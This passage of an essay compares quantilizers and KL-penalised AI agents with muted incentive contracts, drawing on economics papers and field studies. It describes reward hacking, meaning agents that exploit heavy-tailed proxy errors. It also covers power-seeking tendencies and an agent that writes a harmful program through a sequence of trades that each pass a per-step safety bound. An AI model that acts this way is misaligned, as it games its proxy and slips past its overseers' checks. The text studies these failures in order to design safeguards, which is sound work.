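A quantity has heavy tails if the chance that it exceeds x falls more slowly than any exponential as x grows, as with financial returns. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) prove in *Catastrophic Goodhart* that limiting KL divergence does not limit the mean of such a quantity. For any heavy-tailed distribution with a finite mean, there are distributions with arbitrarily high means and arbitrarily small KL divergence from it.

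The proof moves a little probability far into the tail, raising the chance of exceeding a huge value t to M/t. This adds at least about M to the mean, because every value beyond t is at least t. The KL divergence is about M/t times the logarithm of how much more likely those values have become. With heavy tails, this logarithm grows more slowly than t, so the divergence shrinks to zero as t rises.

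Suppose the harm exceeds x with probability 1/x³ under γ, for any x above 1. Its mean is then 1.5 and its standard deviation about 0.87. An agent with a 1-in-15,000 chance of harm above a million raises expected harm to about 101, with a KL divergence of only 0.002. A 0.1-quantilizer has a KL divergence of 2.3, more than 1,000 times as large, but its cap limits expected harm to at most 15, and its χ² divergence of 9 lowers that limit to about 4.

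Muting doesn't solve this problem. In the model that combined the two methods, the KL-penalised agent weights each action by exp(bU/λ). If the proxy is heavy-tailed, these weights sum to infinity for every positive b, so there is no best distribution and the agent can always do better by moving further into the tail. Halving the slope of a heavy-tailed reward leaves its tail heavy, and only a slope of zero removes the incentive. Clipping the reward at some maximum solves the problem, but Kwa and colleagues warn that a stock-trading agent with clipped rewards would have no reason to consider very large gains and losses.

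The cap limits harm in these cases, but it cannot make the proxy informative. Kwa and colleagues also study an agent that, like a quantilizer, picks at random among actions scoring above a threshold. They assume the proxy is true value plus an independent error with a much heavier tail. As the threshold rises, the average true value of the selected actions falls back to its average under γ, because the highest scores come almost entirely from error. So a quantilizer with a very small q gains almost nothing over sampling from γ.

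The results are much better when errors are light-tailed and independent of true value. If true value also has no upper limit, weakening the KL penalty raises it without limit. But independence is a strong assumption, and errors that merely average zero at every level of true value don't give the same guarantee. Kwa and colleagues describe a case in which only actions of middle value have errors. The highest scores then come from those actions, and stricter selection stops helping.

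Whether real proxies have heavy tails is an empirical question. Kwa and colleagues examined two reward models, which are programs trained to score text as a human judge would. On text from an ordinary language model, the scores looked roughly normally distributed. A search for high-scoring strings also found nothing that would let an agent raise its score much while keeping the KL divergence low. Zhang and colleagues later found heavier tails after training a system to attack a reward model with sequences of tokens, the units of text these models process. Light tails on ordinary text therefore don't guarantee light tails when an agent is searching for errors.

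Zhang and colleagues prove that a limit on Rényi divergence of any order above 1 keeps the average reward bounded if the reward's tail falls like exp(−x^θ) for some positive θ. This includes heavy tails with θ below 1, but not power-law tails. For those, the order must be high enough to make the average in Hölder's inequality finite.

### Repeated decisions

Applying a quantilizer many times can greatly weaken Taylor's single-decision bound. Suppose an agent picks a number between 0 and 1 in each of two rounds and scores the sum. Under γ, all pairs are equally likely. If the agent uses a 0.125-quantilizer separately in each round, both numbers fall between 0.875 and 1. Such pairs make up 1/64 of all pairs, so if they cause all the harm, the agent's expected harm is 64 times the average under γ.

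The agent could instead treat the pair as one action and sample from the top eighth of pairs, those with a sum of at least 1.5. Expected harm is then at most 8 times its average under γ, but the score is lower, with an average sum of 1.67 instead of 1.875.

Over T rounds, the per-round caps multiply to (1/q)ᵀ. With q = 0.1, some ten-round sequences can be 10 billion times as likely as under γ. To keep the cap on whole sequences at 10, the agent would need a q of about 0.79 in each round, which is close to sampling from γ.

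The bound holds again if harm is additive, meaning that the total is the sum of a separate harm from each round. Each round's expected harm is then at most 1/q times what it would be under γ, and so is the expected total. The agent can therefore use the same q in every round, however many there are.

The assumption can be dangerous. Suppose a trading program buys or sells one share every minute, and γ is a coin toss. Another computer records each purchase as a 0 and each sale as a 1, and after a million minutes it runs the resulting file as a program. An agent could choose its trades to write a harmful program. No single trade is more than twice as likely as under γ, so the additive bound allows at most twice the harm. But all the harm comes from the exact sequence, which would be almost impossible under γ. A quantilizer that handled each minute independently would be extremely unlikely to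 produce that sequence. The additive condition may therefore allow far more than a designer wants without making ordinary repeated quantilization unsafe.

Researchers have extended the additive version to agents whose actions affect the situations they face later. The harm is then a sum of penalties for the states the agent visits, and the cap applies to how often it visits each state. If t is the largest factor by which the agent raises the frequency of any state, the best guarantee comes from maximising the average score minus tk, as in the single-decision case. When future rewards are discounted at a constant rate, the agent can follow one fixed rule throughout, and an efficient algorithm can find it. The rule is no longer a simple draw from a top fraction, because an agent can't visit states in arbitrary proportions. The bound still doesn't cover harm that depends on a whole sequence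 unless the definition of a state records enough of the past.

Laidlaw and colleagues likewise apply their limit to the frequency of states and actions. They prove that almost no limit on the choices at each step can guarantee true value in general. In one of their simulations, a program that gave diabetic patients slightly less insulin at each step made choices close to the base policy's, but the patients' glucose levels ended up far outside the healthy range. Limits on states are harder to apply, because designers have to estimate from samples how the visit frequencies compare. *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (2026) bounds the error in that estimate.

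Repetition causes less trouble for the contract. In the 1987 model by Holmström and Milgrom, the slope of the best linear wage is the same as if the agent had made one choice at the beginning, and the agent works at a constant rate whatever has happened so far. This is because the agent's attitude to risk doesn't depend on past earnings, so the agent faces the same problem at every moment.

The 1987 result is about the best slope when the employer knows the costs and values. If the employer is wrong about h, the mistake recurs every period. At h = 3, each monthly contract with a slope of 0.5 loses 1.25, so a year of them loses 15. The losses add rather than multiply only because the model makes profit the cumulative result of steady effort. Like the additive version of quantilization, the model leaves out harm that arises from a particular sequence of actions.

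### Contracts for an agent with unknown options

Holmström and Milgrom suspected in 1987 that linear pay is popular because it is robust, and that no traditional model, in which the employer assigns a probability to everything, could show this well. The model in Carroll's *Robustness and Linear Contracts* (2015) is the closest match in contract theory to the quantilizer's guarantee. The employer instead knows some of the agent's available actions but nothing about any others the agent may have, and judges each contract by its worst result over every possible set of extra actions. Both sides are risk-neutral, and pay can never be negative.

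Suppose the contract gives the agent a third of output, and some known action would leave the agent with an expected 400 after the cost of effort. The agent will choose an unknown action only if it is worth at least 400 too, so the expected wage must be at least 400. The employer keeps two dollars for every dollar paid and can therefore count on at least 800. For a general slope b, the guarantee is

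(1 − b)/b × (the agent's best payoff from known actions)

Carroll proves that no deterministic contract has a better guarantee than the best linear one. The employer knows only a lower limit on the agent's payoff, and a linear contract is the most effective way to turn that into a lower limit on the employer's own payoff.

If the only known action produces an average output of Y at a cost of C to the agent, the formula gives a best slope of √(C/Y) and a guarantee of (√Y − √C)². With Y = 100 and C = 25, the slope is 0.5 and the guarantee is 25. An employer who was certain that the agent had no other options could keep almost 75, so guarding against unknown actions lowers the amount the employer can count on by almost 50.

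With muted incentives, as with a quantilizer, the designer chooses the rule first, and the guarantee then holds for everything in a large class. Both guarantees are relative to a trusted starting point, which is the set of known actions for muted incentives and γ for the quantilizer. Neither guarantee includes a share of the gains from excellent actions that the designer doesn't know about.

Randomisation helps in both settings. *Randomization is Optimal in the Robust Principal-Agent Problem* (Kambhampati, 2022) shows that whenever the best linear contract has a positive slope, an employer can improve the guarantee by choosing at random among several linear contracts. This assumes that the worst case cannot depend on which contract is drawn. However, the employer randomises over pay, and the agent still picks its favourite action once it knows the contract.

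Carroll's guarantee holds up better under repetition. *Robust Contracts with Exploration* (2022) considers an employer who hires the same agent for several periods and could use the early periods to learn about the agent's unknown actions. The employer gets the best overall guarantee by offering Carroll's contract every period. The employer's payoffs add up across periods, so nothing like the 64-fold increase in harm can occur.

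This result is hard to apply to incomplete measures, mainly because Carroll assumes the contract can depend on output, which is everything the employer values apart from the wage. Later extensions mostly keep some version of this assumption. *Optimal Robust Contract Design* (2024) allows several measurements, but one of them is the employer's own monetary reward. In *Distributional Robustness of Linear Contracts* (2026), the employer is unsure how effort affects outcomes rather than which actions are available, but pay still depends on observable outcomes. *An Introduction to Contract Theory for Computer Scientists* (2026) describes a similar result for an employer who knows the average reward from each action but not how the rewards vary around it.

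The guarantee disappears if pay depends on a proxy and harm is unlimited. If pay rises with the proxy at all, the agent might have an action, unknown to the employer, that takes no effort, raises the proxy and does enormous damage. The agent would take it, so the employer's possible loss has no limit. Only a slope of zero avoids this, and only if an agent who is indifferent between actions does what the employer prefers.

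A limit on the harm per point restores a guarantee and also produces muted pay. This extension is not in Carroll's paper. Suppose that no action, known or unknown, does harm worth more than a share z of the points it adds to the proxy. The employer then keeps at least 1 − z − b of true value for each point, and the guarantee becomes

(1 − z − b)/b × (the agent's best payoff from known actions)

With one known action, which now produces Y points on the proxy, the best slope is √((1 − z)C/Y). This is Carroll's slope multiplied by √(1 − z). In the numerical example, a z of 0.36 reduces the slope from 0.5 to 0.4 and the guarantee from 25 to 9.

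The ordinary formulas for muted pay require the employer to know the actual rate of harm. Here the employer instead needs an upper limit on harm that holds for every action the agent might discover, whereas a quantilizer's designer needs to know only the average harm under the base distribution γ.

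## What default behaviour does each method rely on?

At q = 1 a quantilizer samples from γ, and at a slope of zero an employee does whatever people do for a fixed wage. Both methods move behaviour towards these defaults when the proxy is untrustworthy, so neither can guarantee more safety than its default provides. Knowing the average harm under γ is reassuring only if γ is an acceptable default.

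### A fixed wage when the unmeasured work is essential

Holmström and Milgrom use the home-remodelling contractor mentioned earlier to prove that a fixed wage can be the best contract. The contractor spends t₁ hours a week on work that the homeowner cannot measure, such as courtesy, attention to detail and helpful advice, and t₂ hours on finishing on time, which the homeowner can measure. The job is worth B(t₁, t₂), and the unmeasured work is essential, so B(0, t₂) = 0 however punctual the contractor is. Both kinds of work are equally tiring, so the contractor's cost C depends only on the total hours. The contractor will happily work up to t̄ hours without any incentive, and C is lowest at t̄.

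One of the three kinds of linear contract that the proof compares has a slope of zero. Under this contract, the contractor works t̄ hours and is indifferent about how to divide them, so the homeowner can ask for the most valuable division. The surplus is then the maximum of B(t₁, t̄ − t₁) over t₁, minus C(t̄).

If the slope is positive, the contractor earns money for an hour spent on finishing on time but not for an hour spent on courtesy, although both are equally tiring. The contractor therefore spends every hour on the measured task, so t₁ is zero and the job is worthless. The surplus is then at most −C(t̄), because C is lowest at t̄.

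With a negative slope, the contractor does no measured work and spends t̄ hours on unmeasured work. The homeowner could get the same division of hours under a fixed wage by asking for it, so the negative slope gains nothing. Risk aversion would add a further cost to any nonzero slope, but the fixed wage is best even when the contractor is risk-neutral.

As an invented example, suppose the job is worth 50·√(t₁t₂) dollars a week and t̄ is 40 hours. Under a fixed wage, the homeowner asks for 20 hours of each kind of work and gets $1,000 of value. With even a tiny bonus for punctuality, the contractor spends all the time on punctuality and the value falls to zero. Real contractors don't switch so abruptly. The model produces this jump because it treats the two kinds of work as perfect substitutes, whereas in the earlier teacher formula the best slope falls gradually as competition between the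 tasks increases.

Holmström and Milgrom apply the same reasoning to people who divide their time between their own projects and teamwork. If nobody can tell who contributed what to the team, rewarding individual projects draws effort away from teamwork. For this reason, they think piece rates may be especially damaging in large hierarchies.

The proposition makes two assumptions about default behaviour. The first is that people do some work without incentive pay because they enjoy it up to a limit, t̄. If t̄ is zero, the contractor does nothing for a fixed wage and a bonus produces only punctuality, so no linear contract based on this measure makes the job worth doing. The second is that an indifferent agent follows instructions. A contractor who ignored them and spent 36 hours on one task and 4 on the other would produce $600 of value instead of $1,000.

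Some evidence fits the assumption about instructions. Erin Anderson found that electronics firms were more likely to employ their own sales staff where non-selling work, such as promoting new products, was important. Independent representatives on commission had no reason to do that work. The finding doesn't show how much of that work the salaried staff did.

### When only imitation has a guarantee

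A result Carey proves for AI systems also sometimes favours giving the proxy no weight. So far I(a), the term Carey adds to the proxy to get true value, has been −c, which is never positive. In Carey's theorems, it can be positive or negative, provided its average under γ is at least −k. The reasoning is that a teacher who leaves something out of the instructions has to demonstrate it.

The best rule depends on what limits the designer can put on I:

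| Limits on I | Rule with the best guarantee | Guaranteed true value |
|---|---|---|
| At most u, no lower limit | A quantilizer | E_q[U] − k/q − u(1 − q)/q |
| At least −ℓ, no upper limit | The highest-scoring action, or sampling from γ | The larger of max U − ℓ and E_γ[U] − k |
| None | Sampling from γ | E_γ[U] − k |

Here E_q[U] is the quantilizer's expected score and E_γ[U] is the average score under γ.

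The top row extends Taylor's theorem, which covers the case u = 0. If I is never above u, then u − I is never negative, so we can treat it as the harm. Its average under γ is at most k + u, so the probability cap limits its average under the quantilizer to (k + u)/q. Rearranging gives the formula.

Even a modest u lowers the guarantee considerably. In the earlier example, with scores spread evenly from 0 to 100 and k = 1, the best guarantee is 85.9 when u is zero. When u is 10, the best q rises from 0.14 to 0.47 and the guarantee falls to 63. Once u reaches 49, the best q is 1, so the designer can do no better than sampling from γ, which guarantees 49. Hidden benefits lower the guarantee because they can offset much larger hidden harms in the average, and a quantilizer may drop the beneficial actions and keep the harmful ones.

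In the middle row, losses are limited to ℓ but hidden benefits are unlimited. An adversary can put the full loss ℓ on every action a quantilizer takes and balance the average with benefits on the actions it drops, so the quantilizer risks the same loss as a maximiser and has a lower score. Any other rule is a mixture of γ and a second distribution that avoids at least one action in γ. The adversary can do the same to the second distribution, so the rule's guarantee is at most a weighted average of the two values in the table, which can't exceed the larger of them. In the example, the designer should take the highest-scoring action if ℓ is below 51 and sample from γ otherwise.

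If hidden effects can be of any size, any departure from γ can be disastrous. A rule that differs from γ must take some action more often than γ does and another less often. Suppose it raises one action from 1% to 2% and drops another from 1% to zero. If the first has a hidden harm of a million and the second a hidden benefit of a million, the two cancel under γ, but the rule loses 20,000 on average. An adversary can make this loss arbitrarily large by choosing larger hidden effects.

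An upper limit on hidden benefits is plausible for a narrow task such as making coffee, where ordinary actions seldom do much unseen good, but it is hard to defend for a system that acts freely in the economy.

Pure imitation and the fixed wage both give the proxy no weight, and in both models even the smallest departure from these defaults can cause a very large loss. But in the contractor model, the loss is no larger than the value of the job, and the homeowner should expect it whenever there is a bonus. In Carey's model, the loss is a worst case that may never occur. The fixed wage also lets the homeowner give instructions, which an indifferent contractor can follow. A program that samples from γ only matches the demonstrators' average performance, and its designers can improve on that only by finding better demonstrators.

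### How the base distribution can fail

According to MIRI, Taylor found that quantilizers behave poorly when ordinary actions tend to have very high or very low expected utility. Butterfly effects could make this common. For example, a trade might delay someone's journey and so prevent or cause an accident.

Suppose half the actions in γ have a hidden benefit of 1,000 and half have a hidden harm of 1,000. Sampling from γ then does no net harm on average. Taylor's bound excludes the benefits, so it counts an average harm of 500 for γ and limits a 0.5-quantilizer's average harm to 1,000. The quantilizer reaches that limit if the harmful actions are the higher-scoring half. If hidden effects are unrelated to the score, it is equally likely to pick either kind of action and does no net harm on average. The danger is greatest when high scores tend to come with hidden harm, as when a market crash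 makes a trade profitable.

The top fraction can also consist mostly of bad actions. In some tasks, only harmful actions score very highly, so any small q selects them. Suppose the top tenth of actions in the 0-to-100 example each cause a harm of 200, so k is 20. A 0.1-quantilizer then takes a harmful action every time and has a net value of −105. The theorem still holds, since the harm is exactly ten times the average under γ, but q is far too small. The best q for this k, 0.63 as before, gives a net value of about 37, compared with 30 from γ.

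A designer who doesn't know k may get no warning before a failure. *Embedded Agency* compares the setting to a knob. Turning it seems to improve performance while the risk grows, until the system fails, perhaps suddenly. In the example, lowering q always raises the measured score. Designers can reduce the danger by choosing tasks that have safe, high-scoring solutions. For example, if the task is to make a single paperclip with steel and simple tools at hand, and the score can't rise after the first one, many harmless plans will reach the top score.

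Using a uniform base distribution is a more basic mistake, because it treats every option as equally trustworthy. Turner and Tadepalli (2022) prove in *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* that a quantilizer with a uniform base still tends to choose outcomes from larger sets of options. They call this seeking power because an agent usually has to stay active and gain resources to keep many options open.

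Their simplest example comes from the video game Pac-Man. The player can die immediately, or survive and reach either a cherry or an apple. There are six ways to assign the values 10, 5 and 0 to the three outcomes, and a maximiser survives under four of them. A 0.5-quantilizer with a uniform base distribution takes the best outcome two-thirds of the time and the next best one-third. It is more likely to survive than to die under the same four assignments. Averaged over all six, a q-quantilizer's chance of survival is two-thirds for any q, because the player survives in two of the three outcomes.

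More generally, if one set of outcomes contains n copies of another, at least n times as many goals favour the larger set as favour the smaller. This counts possible goals, so it doesn't give the probability that any particular system will seek power. Turner and Tadepalli add that the tendency is less worrying when it concerns immediate actions instead of final outcomes. They give the example of a car, where turning the steering wheel at random is not the same as driving to a random destination.

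The result is a reason to avoid uniform bases. If 90% of the outcomes in a uniform base involve seizing control of a resource, an agent sampling from that base will do so 90% of the time, and the cap offers no protection. The result doesn't apply directly to a γ modelled on careful people, because the cap limits how often a quantilizer does what such people seldom do. But a human base may also have some of this problem, since people like to accumulate money and keep their options open.

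Nobody can write down the distribution of what careful people would do, so designers would have to train a model to predict it. Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024) show in *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* that when the base is a Bayesian prediction of a trusted policy, a KL penalty for departing from it no longer reliably controls an advanced agent. They propose replacing the principle in their title with "Don't do anything I mightn't do".

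Prediction errors also affect a quantilizer, though the cap limits how much it can magnify them. If people would never take some catastrophic action but the predictor gives it a probability of 1 in 1,000, a 0.1-quantilizer may take it 1 time in 100. Taylor's bound is then relative to the average harm of the predicted actions, which can be much higher than the average harm of what people actually do.

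### Hiring people who care about the neglected goal

Employers, like designers, can't count on a good default, but they have some choice over whom they hire. In *Misaligned agents*, Chaigneau and Sahuguet (2026) cite evidence that people bring their own priorities to work. Corporate researchers accept lower pay to do fundamental science, and doctors are reluctant to consider the cost of treatments they prescribe.

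Chaigneau and Sahuguet argue that it can be better to hire someone who cares too much about whatever is hard to measure than someone who shares the employer's goals. Earlier economic models usually recommended hiring people with shared goals. If a firm can measure a product's cost more accurately than its quality, it should pick a product manager who values quality more than the firm does and offer that manager strong financial incentives to cut costs.

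Chaigneau, Edmans and Sahuguet (2026), in *The Value of Non-Value-Maximizing Managers*, develop the argument for companies that want both profits and social impact. A manager learns how productive each activity currently is and divides a budget between them. Without incentive pay, the manager would give impact a preferred share d, and moving away from d is costly to the manager. With slopes b₁ on measured impact and b₂ on measured profits, the share is

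a = d + (b₁p₁ − b₂p₂)/m

where p₁ and p₂ are how strongly each measure responds to money in the current situation, and m is the manager's resistance to leaving d. Incentives are useful because they make the manager act on private information about p₁ and p₂. But p₁ and p₂ both average 1, so a steeper slope on profits also moves money away from impact on average.

Muting the profit slope would reduce that distortion, but it would also lose the information. The firm can instead hire a manager whose d exceeds the firm's preferred share by (b₂ − b₁)/m, so that the manager's bias exactly cancels the average effect of the incentives.

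In a numerical example of this result, the manager and the firm find departures from their preferred shares equally costly, and all the cost weights and spreads equal 1. Measured profits have a correlation of 0.8 with true profits, and measured impact is uncorrelated with true impact.

| | Manager who shares the firm's priorities | Manager biased towards impact by 0.2 |
|---|---|---|
| Best slope on profits | 0.27 | 0.30 |
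| Best slope on impact | 0.13 | 0.10 |
| Average impact share, relative to the firm's preference | −0.13 | 0 |
| Surplus without incentive pay | 0 | −0.02 |
| Surplus at the best slopes | 0.107 | 0.120 |

Surplus here is relative to a manager who shares the firm's priorities and receives a fixed wage. The biased manager is the worse choice under a fixed wage but the better choice with incentives. Although the impact measure is useless, the impact slope is positive for both managers because it partly offsets the effect of the profit slope.

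Hiring a biased manager helps only when the firm can measure one goal better than the other. The firm should hire someone who shares its priorities if both measures are equally good, or if it can observe everything the manager knows and dictate the decision. Chaigneau and colleagues distinguish their approach from Holmström and Milgrom's proposal to give measurable and unmeasurable tasks to different people, since nobody can split a single budget decision that way.

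The theory could explain some odd pay practices. Companies often announce a social purpose while tying executives' pay mainly to the share price, hospitals tie chief executives' pay more to finances than to quality of care, and some churches pay clergy for performance. Critics call the corporate statements greenwashing. In the model, a sincere firm with a manager biased towards its mission could produce the same pattern, but it's impossible to tell from the pattern alone which explanation is correct.

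It also matters whether the firm can observe the bias. Chaigneau and colleagues contrast their result with a model by Roland Bénabou and Jean Tirole in which the firm cannot observe people's motivation. In that model, people who care more about impact choose profit incentives that are equal to or weaker than other people's.

### A more cautious base distribution

The counterpart for a quantilizer would be a γ that is deliberately too cautious about whatever the proxy omits. For example, a trading program could imitate people who worry more about market crashes than its operators do. The next table extends the 0-to-100 example to such a γ, assuming that the extra caution lowers the highest score by five points and average harm by 90%.

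| | Ordinary γ | Cautious γ |
|---|---|---|
| Highest score | 100 | 95 |
| Average harm, k | 1 | 0.1 |
| Guaranteed value of sampling from γ | 49 | 47.4 |
| Best q | 0.14 | 0.05 |
| Guaranteed value at the best q | 85.9 | 90.6 |

As with the biased manager, the cautious base scores slightly worse by itself but better when combined with stronger optimisation. Its lower average harm makes a smaller q safe, and the smaller q raises the score by more than the cautious base lowers it.

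A manager's bias has to match the incentives, because too much of it sends too much money to impact. Caution in γ, by contrast, doesn't have to balance anything. Its only drawback is that it removes good actions, though that loss can still be too large. If caution lowered the top score to 80, even a completely harmless γ would guarantee at most 80, which is less than the ordinary γ guarantees.

Firms can also shape default behaviour after hiring. Chaigneau and Sahuguet suggest that an organisation's culture may change what its managers prefer, and that better measurement of a goal should make the culture emphasise it less. The nearest equivalent for language models is to change the text used in pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict text before developers train it further for particular uses.

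*Alignment Pretraining* (2026) reports that adding synthetic documents to that text improved the models' initial tendencies, with only a marginal effect on general capabilities. The method complements later training and needs no new algorithm. *Beyond Safe Data* (2026) describes related work in which extra positive writing about aligned AI systems substantially reduced misaligned actions. These methods improve a model's behaviour in general, whereas the economists' proposal needs the manager's bias to favour the goal that the incentives neglect. A designer following that proposal would first have to identify what the proxy omits, which Taylor's bound doesn't require.

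### What each designer has to estimate

If harm is never negative, a quantilizer's designer needs only the average harm under γ. If ordinary actions can have hidden benefits, the designer also needs an upper limit on those benefits.

Butterfly effects make the average much harder to estimate. With hidden effects of plus or minus 1,000, the average of n observations typically misses the true average by 1,000/√n. Reducing the error to about 1 would take a million observations, assuming someone can trace each effect back to the action that caused it.

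An employer has to estimate how effort responds to pay, which records from a fixed-wage period don't show. The employer could vary pay in a trial and inspect the neglected work closely for a few weeks, but this would be too expensive to do routinely. The contractor proposition needs less information, because the homeowner can choose a fixed fee knowing only that the unmeasured work is essential and competes equally for the contractor's time. But to decide whether the job is worth commissioning, the homeowner still has to estimate t̄, the work the contractor will do without incentive pay.

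A firm that wants a biased manager also has to find out what candidates would do without incentives. Chaigneau and colleagues consider managers who signal their preferences through charitable donations, volunteering and earlier business decisions. In their model, these signals can exaggerate or understate the differences between managers, depending on how firms and managers match.

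## What happens when people are paid less for measured results?

Weaker pay for measured work may lead people to do more of the work that nobody measures. To test this, researchers need a change in how strongly pay depends on measured work and some record of the unmeasured work, which employers seldom keep. The closest field case of muted incentives is a reform of doctors' pay in Quebec, Canada.

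### Lower fees for Quebec's specialists

Until 1999, most specialist physicians in Quebec earned a fee for each service and nothing for teaching or administration. That September, the province began offering them a second contract that combined a daily payment with reduced fees. Dumont, Fortin and colleagues (2008) report in *Physicians' Multitasking and Incentives* that the reduced fee averaged 41% of the old one. The daily payment was 300 Canadian dollars per half-day in hospital, whether the doctor saw patients, taught or did administrative work, but it didn't cover research. A hospital department could switch only by a unanimous vote of its doctors.

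The study follows 423 specialists who switched and 1,697 who kept their full fees, from 1996 to 2000. Data on services and incomes come from billing records, and data on working hours come from an annual survey by the doctors' professional body. That body has no part in paying the doctors, so they had no reason to exaggerate their hours. The switchers had already billed less and taught more than the other specialists before the reform, so Dumont and colleagues compare how each doctor's work changed over time.

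| | Old contract | New contract | Effect of switching |
|---|---|---|---|
| Billable services | Full fee | Reduced fee | −6.2% |
| Hours with patients | Paid through fees | Daily payment and reduced fees | −2.6% |
| Hours of teaching and administration | Unpaid | Daily payment | +7.9% |
| Hours of research | Unpaid | Unpaid | −14.7% |

The number of services fell by more than the hours spent with patients, so the average time per service rose by about 3.8%. The province had wanted longer consultations, and this looks like a shift from quantity to quality. But Dumont and colleagues had no data on patients' health, and some of the extra time may have been breaks between patients. The increase also disappears when they use general practitioners as the comparison group, though general practitioners are a poorer comparison than other specialists because their hours were already following a different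 trend before the reform.

The fall in research doesn't fit a simple account of muting. If lower fees had merely freed time for unpaid work, research should have increased along with teaching. But doctors moved from research, which the daily payment didn't cover, towards the tasks it did. Much of the fall came from paediatricians, and it is not statistically clear in most other specialties. The reform also changed both the fee for each service and the pay for an hour of teaching, so we can't attribute the extra teaching to muting alone.

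The doctors cut their billable services by 6%, a small response to such a large cut in fees. In the earlier gaming example, an agent whose slope fell by 59% would also do 59% less measured work, because that agent does nothing by default. The doctors responded less partly because they still earned full fees in private clinics and outside weekday hours. But most of their work with patients evidently didn't depend on the size of the fee.

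Muting the incentive was also expensive. Doctors who switched earned 8% more while working about an hour less per week, and Dumont and colleagues suggest that a lower daily payment might have been enough. Quebec already had long waiting lists for specialists, so any benefit from longer consultations has to be weighed against longer waits. Because these doctors chose to switch, the results may not apply to a compulsory reform.

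### Hidden defects in Chinese factories

In *Testing the Theory of Multitasking* (2015), Hong, Hossain and colleagues ran an experiment that made pay rise more steeply with measured output, and they also measured quality. They studied 126 workers at five clock and electronics firms in the Chinese province of Fujian. The firms recorded how much each worker produced, but they inspected at most 5% of the products and didn't trace faults to individuals. The researchers hired inspectors to check every unit without the workers' knowledge.

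After a baseline period, each worker spent about a day under a bonus scheme and about a day without one, in random order. For the bonus scheme, workers received a letter offering extra pay for every unit above an hourly target. For the day without a bonus, the letter only encouraged them to work hard. In one session for which the paper gives figures, the bonus added about 40% to base pay.

Hourly output was 25% above the baseline with the bonus and 9% above it with the encouraging letter. The average defect rate was 0.9% at baseline, 1.2% with the letter and 1.6% with the bonus, although the last difference is only marginally significant. Hong and colleagues also report a much larger figure, a 72% rise in defects due to the bonus, from a model that uses logarithms. A quarter of the working hours had no defects, and zero has no logarithm, so they had to add a tiny constant to every rate, which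 makes this figure harder to interpret than the plain averages.

On those averages, the bonus was probably good for output overall. Suppose each unit offers one chance of a defect. For every 100 units a worker made after the encouraging letter, the bonus added about 16 units and 0.66 defects, or roughly 25 extra units for each extra defect. Leaving aside the cost of the bonus, the firm loses only if a defect does more damage than 25 units are worth. That is unlikely for a badly packed wall clock, but one of the firms made alarm devices, and the inspectors counted a badly fitted circuit the same as a badly folded instruction sheet.

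The effect depended on how the workers normally earned their pay:

| Usual pay | Output gain from the bonus, compared with the letter | Defects |
|---|---|---|
| Flat hourly wage | 29 points | Nearly doubled from the baseline |
| Piece rate | 4 points | No clear change |

The 2018 version of the study by Hong and colleagues likewise finds a significant loss of quality only among workers on a flat wage. The piece-rate workers may already have had little quality left to give up for more output. If the effect also works in reverse, trimming a steep piece rate would do little for quality, and most of the improvement would come as pay approached a fixed wage. The experiment did not test this, and the firms, not the researchers, decided which workers had which kind of base pay.

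Earlier studies had found weaker trade-offs or none, and Hong and colleagues think this is because workers in those studies usually knew that someone could see the quality of their work. The windshield installers in Gibbons's success story, for example, had to refit faulty windshields at their own expense. In another study, an economics journal paid its referees to report promptly, and they worked faster. Their recommendations to the editor, who knew their names, were as good as before, but their reports to authors, who did not know their names, became slightly shorter. An employer who can observe quality may therefore have less need to mute pay for measured results, even without formally rewarding quality.

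### Choosing a contract in the laboratory

In *Fairness and Incentives in a Multi-Task Principal-Agent Model*, Fehr and Schmidt (2004) assigned half of a group of students in Munich to act as employers and half as employees. The employers chose between rewarding one measured task and relying on their own judgement. In each of ten rounds, each employer made an offer to a different anonymous employee.

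An employee chose an effort level from 1 to 10 on each of two tasks, and the employer's gross profit was 10 times the product of the two levels. Twelve units of effort therefore earned the employer 360 tokens if split evenly and 270 if split nine and three. Effort cost the employee the same on either task. The employer could see both levels but could base a contract only on the first.

One contract paid a fixed wage plus a piece rate for the first task. The other paid a fixed wage and promised a bonus that the employer could withhold. Since the employer and employee would never meet again, a selfish employer would keep the bonus, and a selfish employee would expect this and do the minimum. On those assumptions, the employer should earn 40 tokens from the best piece rate and nothing from the bonus contract.

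The students did the opposite of what selfish players would do. Of 330 offers, 81% promised a bonus.

| | Piece rate | Promised bonus |
|---|---|---|
| Average effort on the first task | 8.95 | About 6 |
| Average effort on the second task | 2.75 | About 6 |
| Employer's average profit | 67 tokens | 237 tokens |

Total effort was almost the same under both contracts, so the difference in profit came mainly from how employees divided their effort between the two tasks. Employers paid larger bonuses for more effort and smaller ones for uneven effort. But the arrangement was unreliable. A quarter of employees promised a bonus did the minimum on both tasks, and about a quarter of those who put in at least ten units of effort received no bonus.

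These results support replacing a partial measure with a judgement of the whole job, as Lincoln Electric partly does, but they provide much less evidence about muting incentives. Employers could have offered a plain fixed wage by setting the piece rate to zero, but none did. In a companion experiment with a single task, generous fixed wages worked very poorly. That fits the model of the home-remodelling contractor, in which a fixed wage succeeds only if people will do some work without incentive pay. In the laboratory, every additional unit of effort cost the employee money.

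The employer could also see the second task, even though a court could not have verified it. An employer can use a discretionary bonus to punish neglect they see, but the bonus does not protect against harm that stays hidden until after it is paid.

### Teachers in Kenya and India

Holmström and Milgrom began with the example of teacher pay, and trials of it give less support to the fear that rewarding test results crowds out other learning. Glewwe, Ilias and Kremer (2010) studied 100 primary schools in western Kenya. A charity had chosen half of them at random for a two-year prize scheme. Teachers in the winning schools received goods such as suits and tea sets, worth between 21% and 43% of a month's salary. The prizes depended on the school's average results in district exams, with a missed exam counted as a very low score.

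By the second year, the schools scored 0.22 standard deviations higher on the prize formula than the comparison schools. Roughly two-thirds of this gain came from persuading more enrolled pupils to sit the exams. Results among those who sat them also rose, by about 0.14 standard deviations. On a separate exam with no prizes attached, the effect was close to zero.

The teachers' behaviour helps explain the pattern. They held more exam-preparation sessions, and their pupils improved more on multiple-choice questions than on fill-in-the-blank questions. But they did not set more homework and were still absent about a fifth of the time. The gain on the prize formula disappeared once the scheme ended.

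In Gibbons's terms, this resembles gaming without neglect. The prizes led teachers to put more effort into exam technique, but Glewwe and colleagues found no measurable decline in broader outcomes. This may be because the teachers, who were often absent, had time to add exam preparation without cutting other lessons. In a school where teachers already worked hard, the extra preparation might have displaced other teaching. The estimates are also imprecise, and the difference between the effects on the rewarded and unrewarded exams is not statistically significant.

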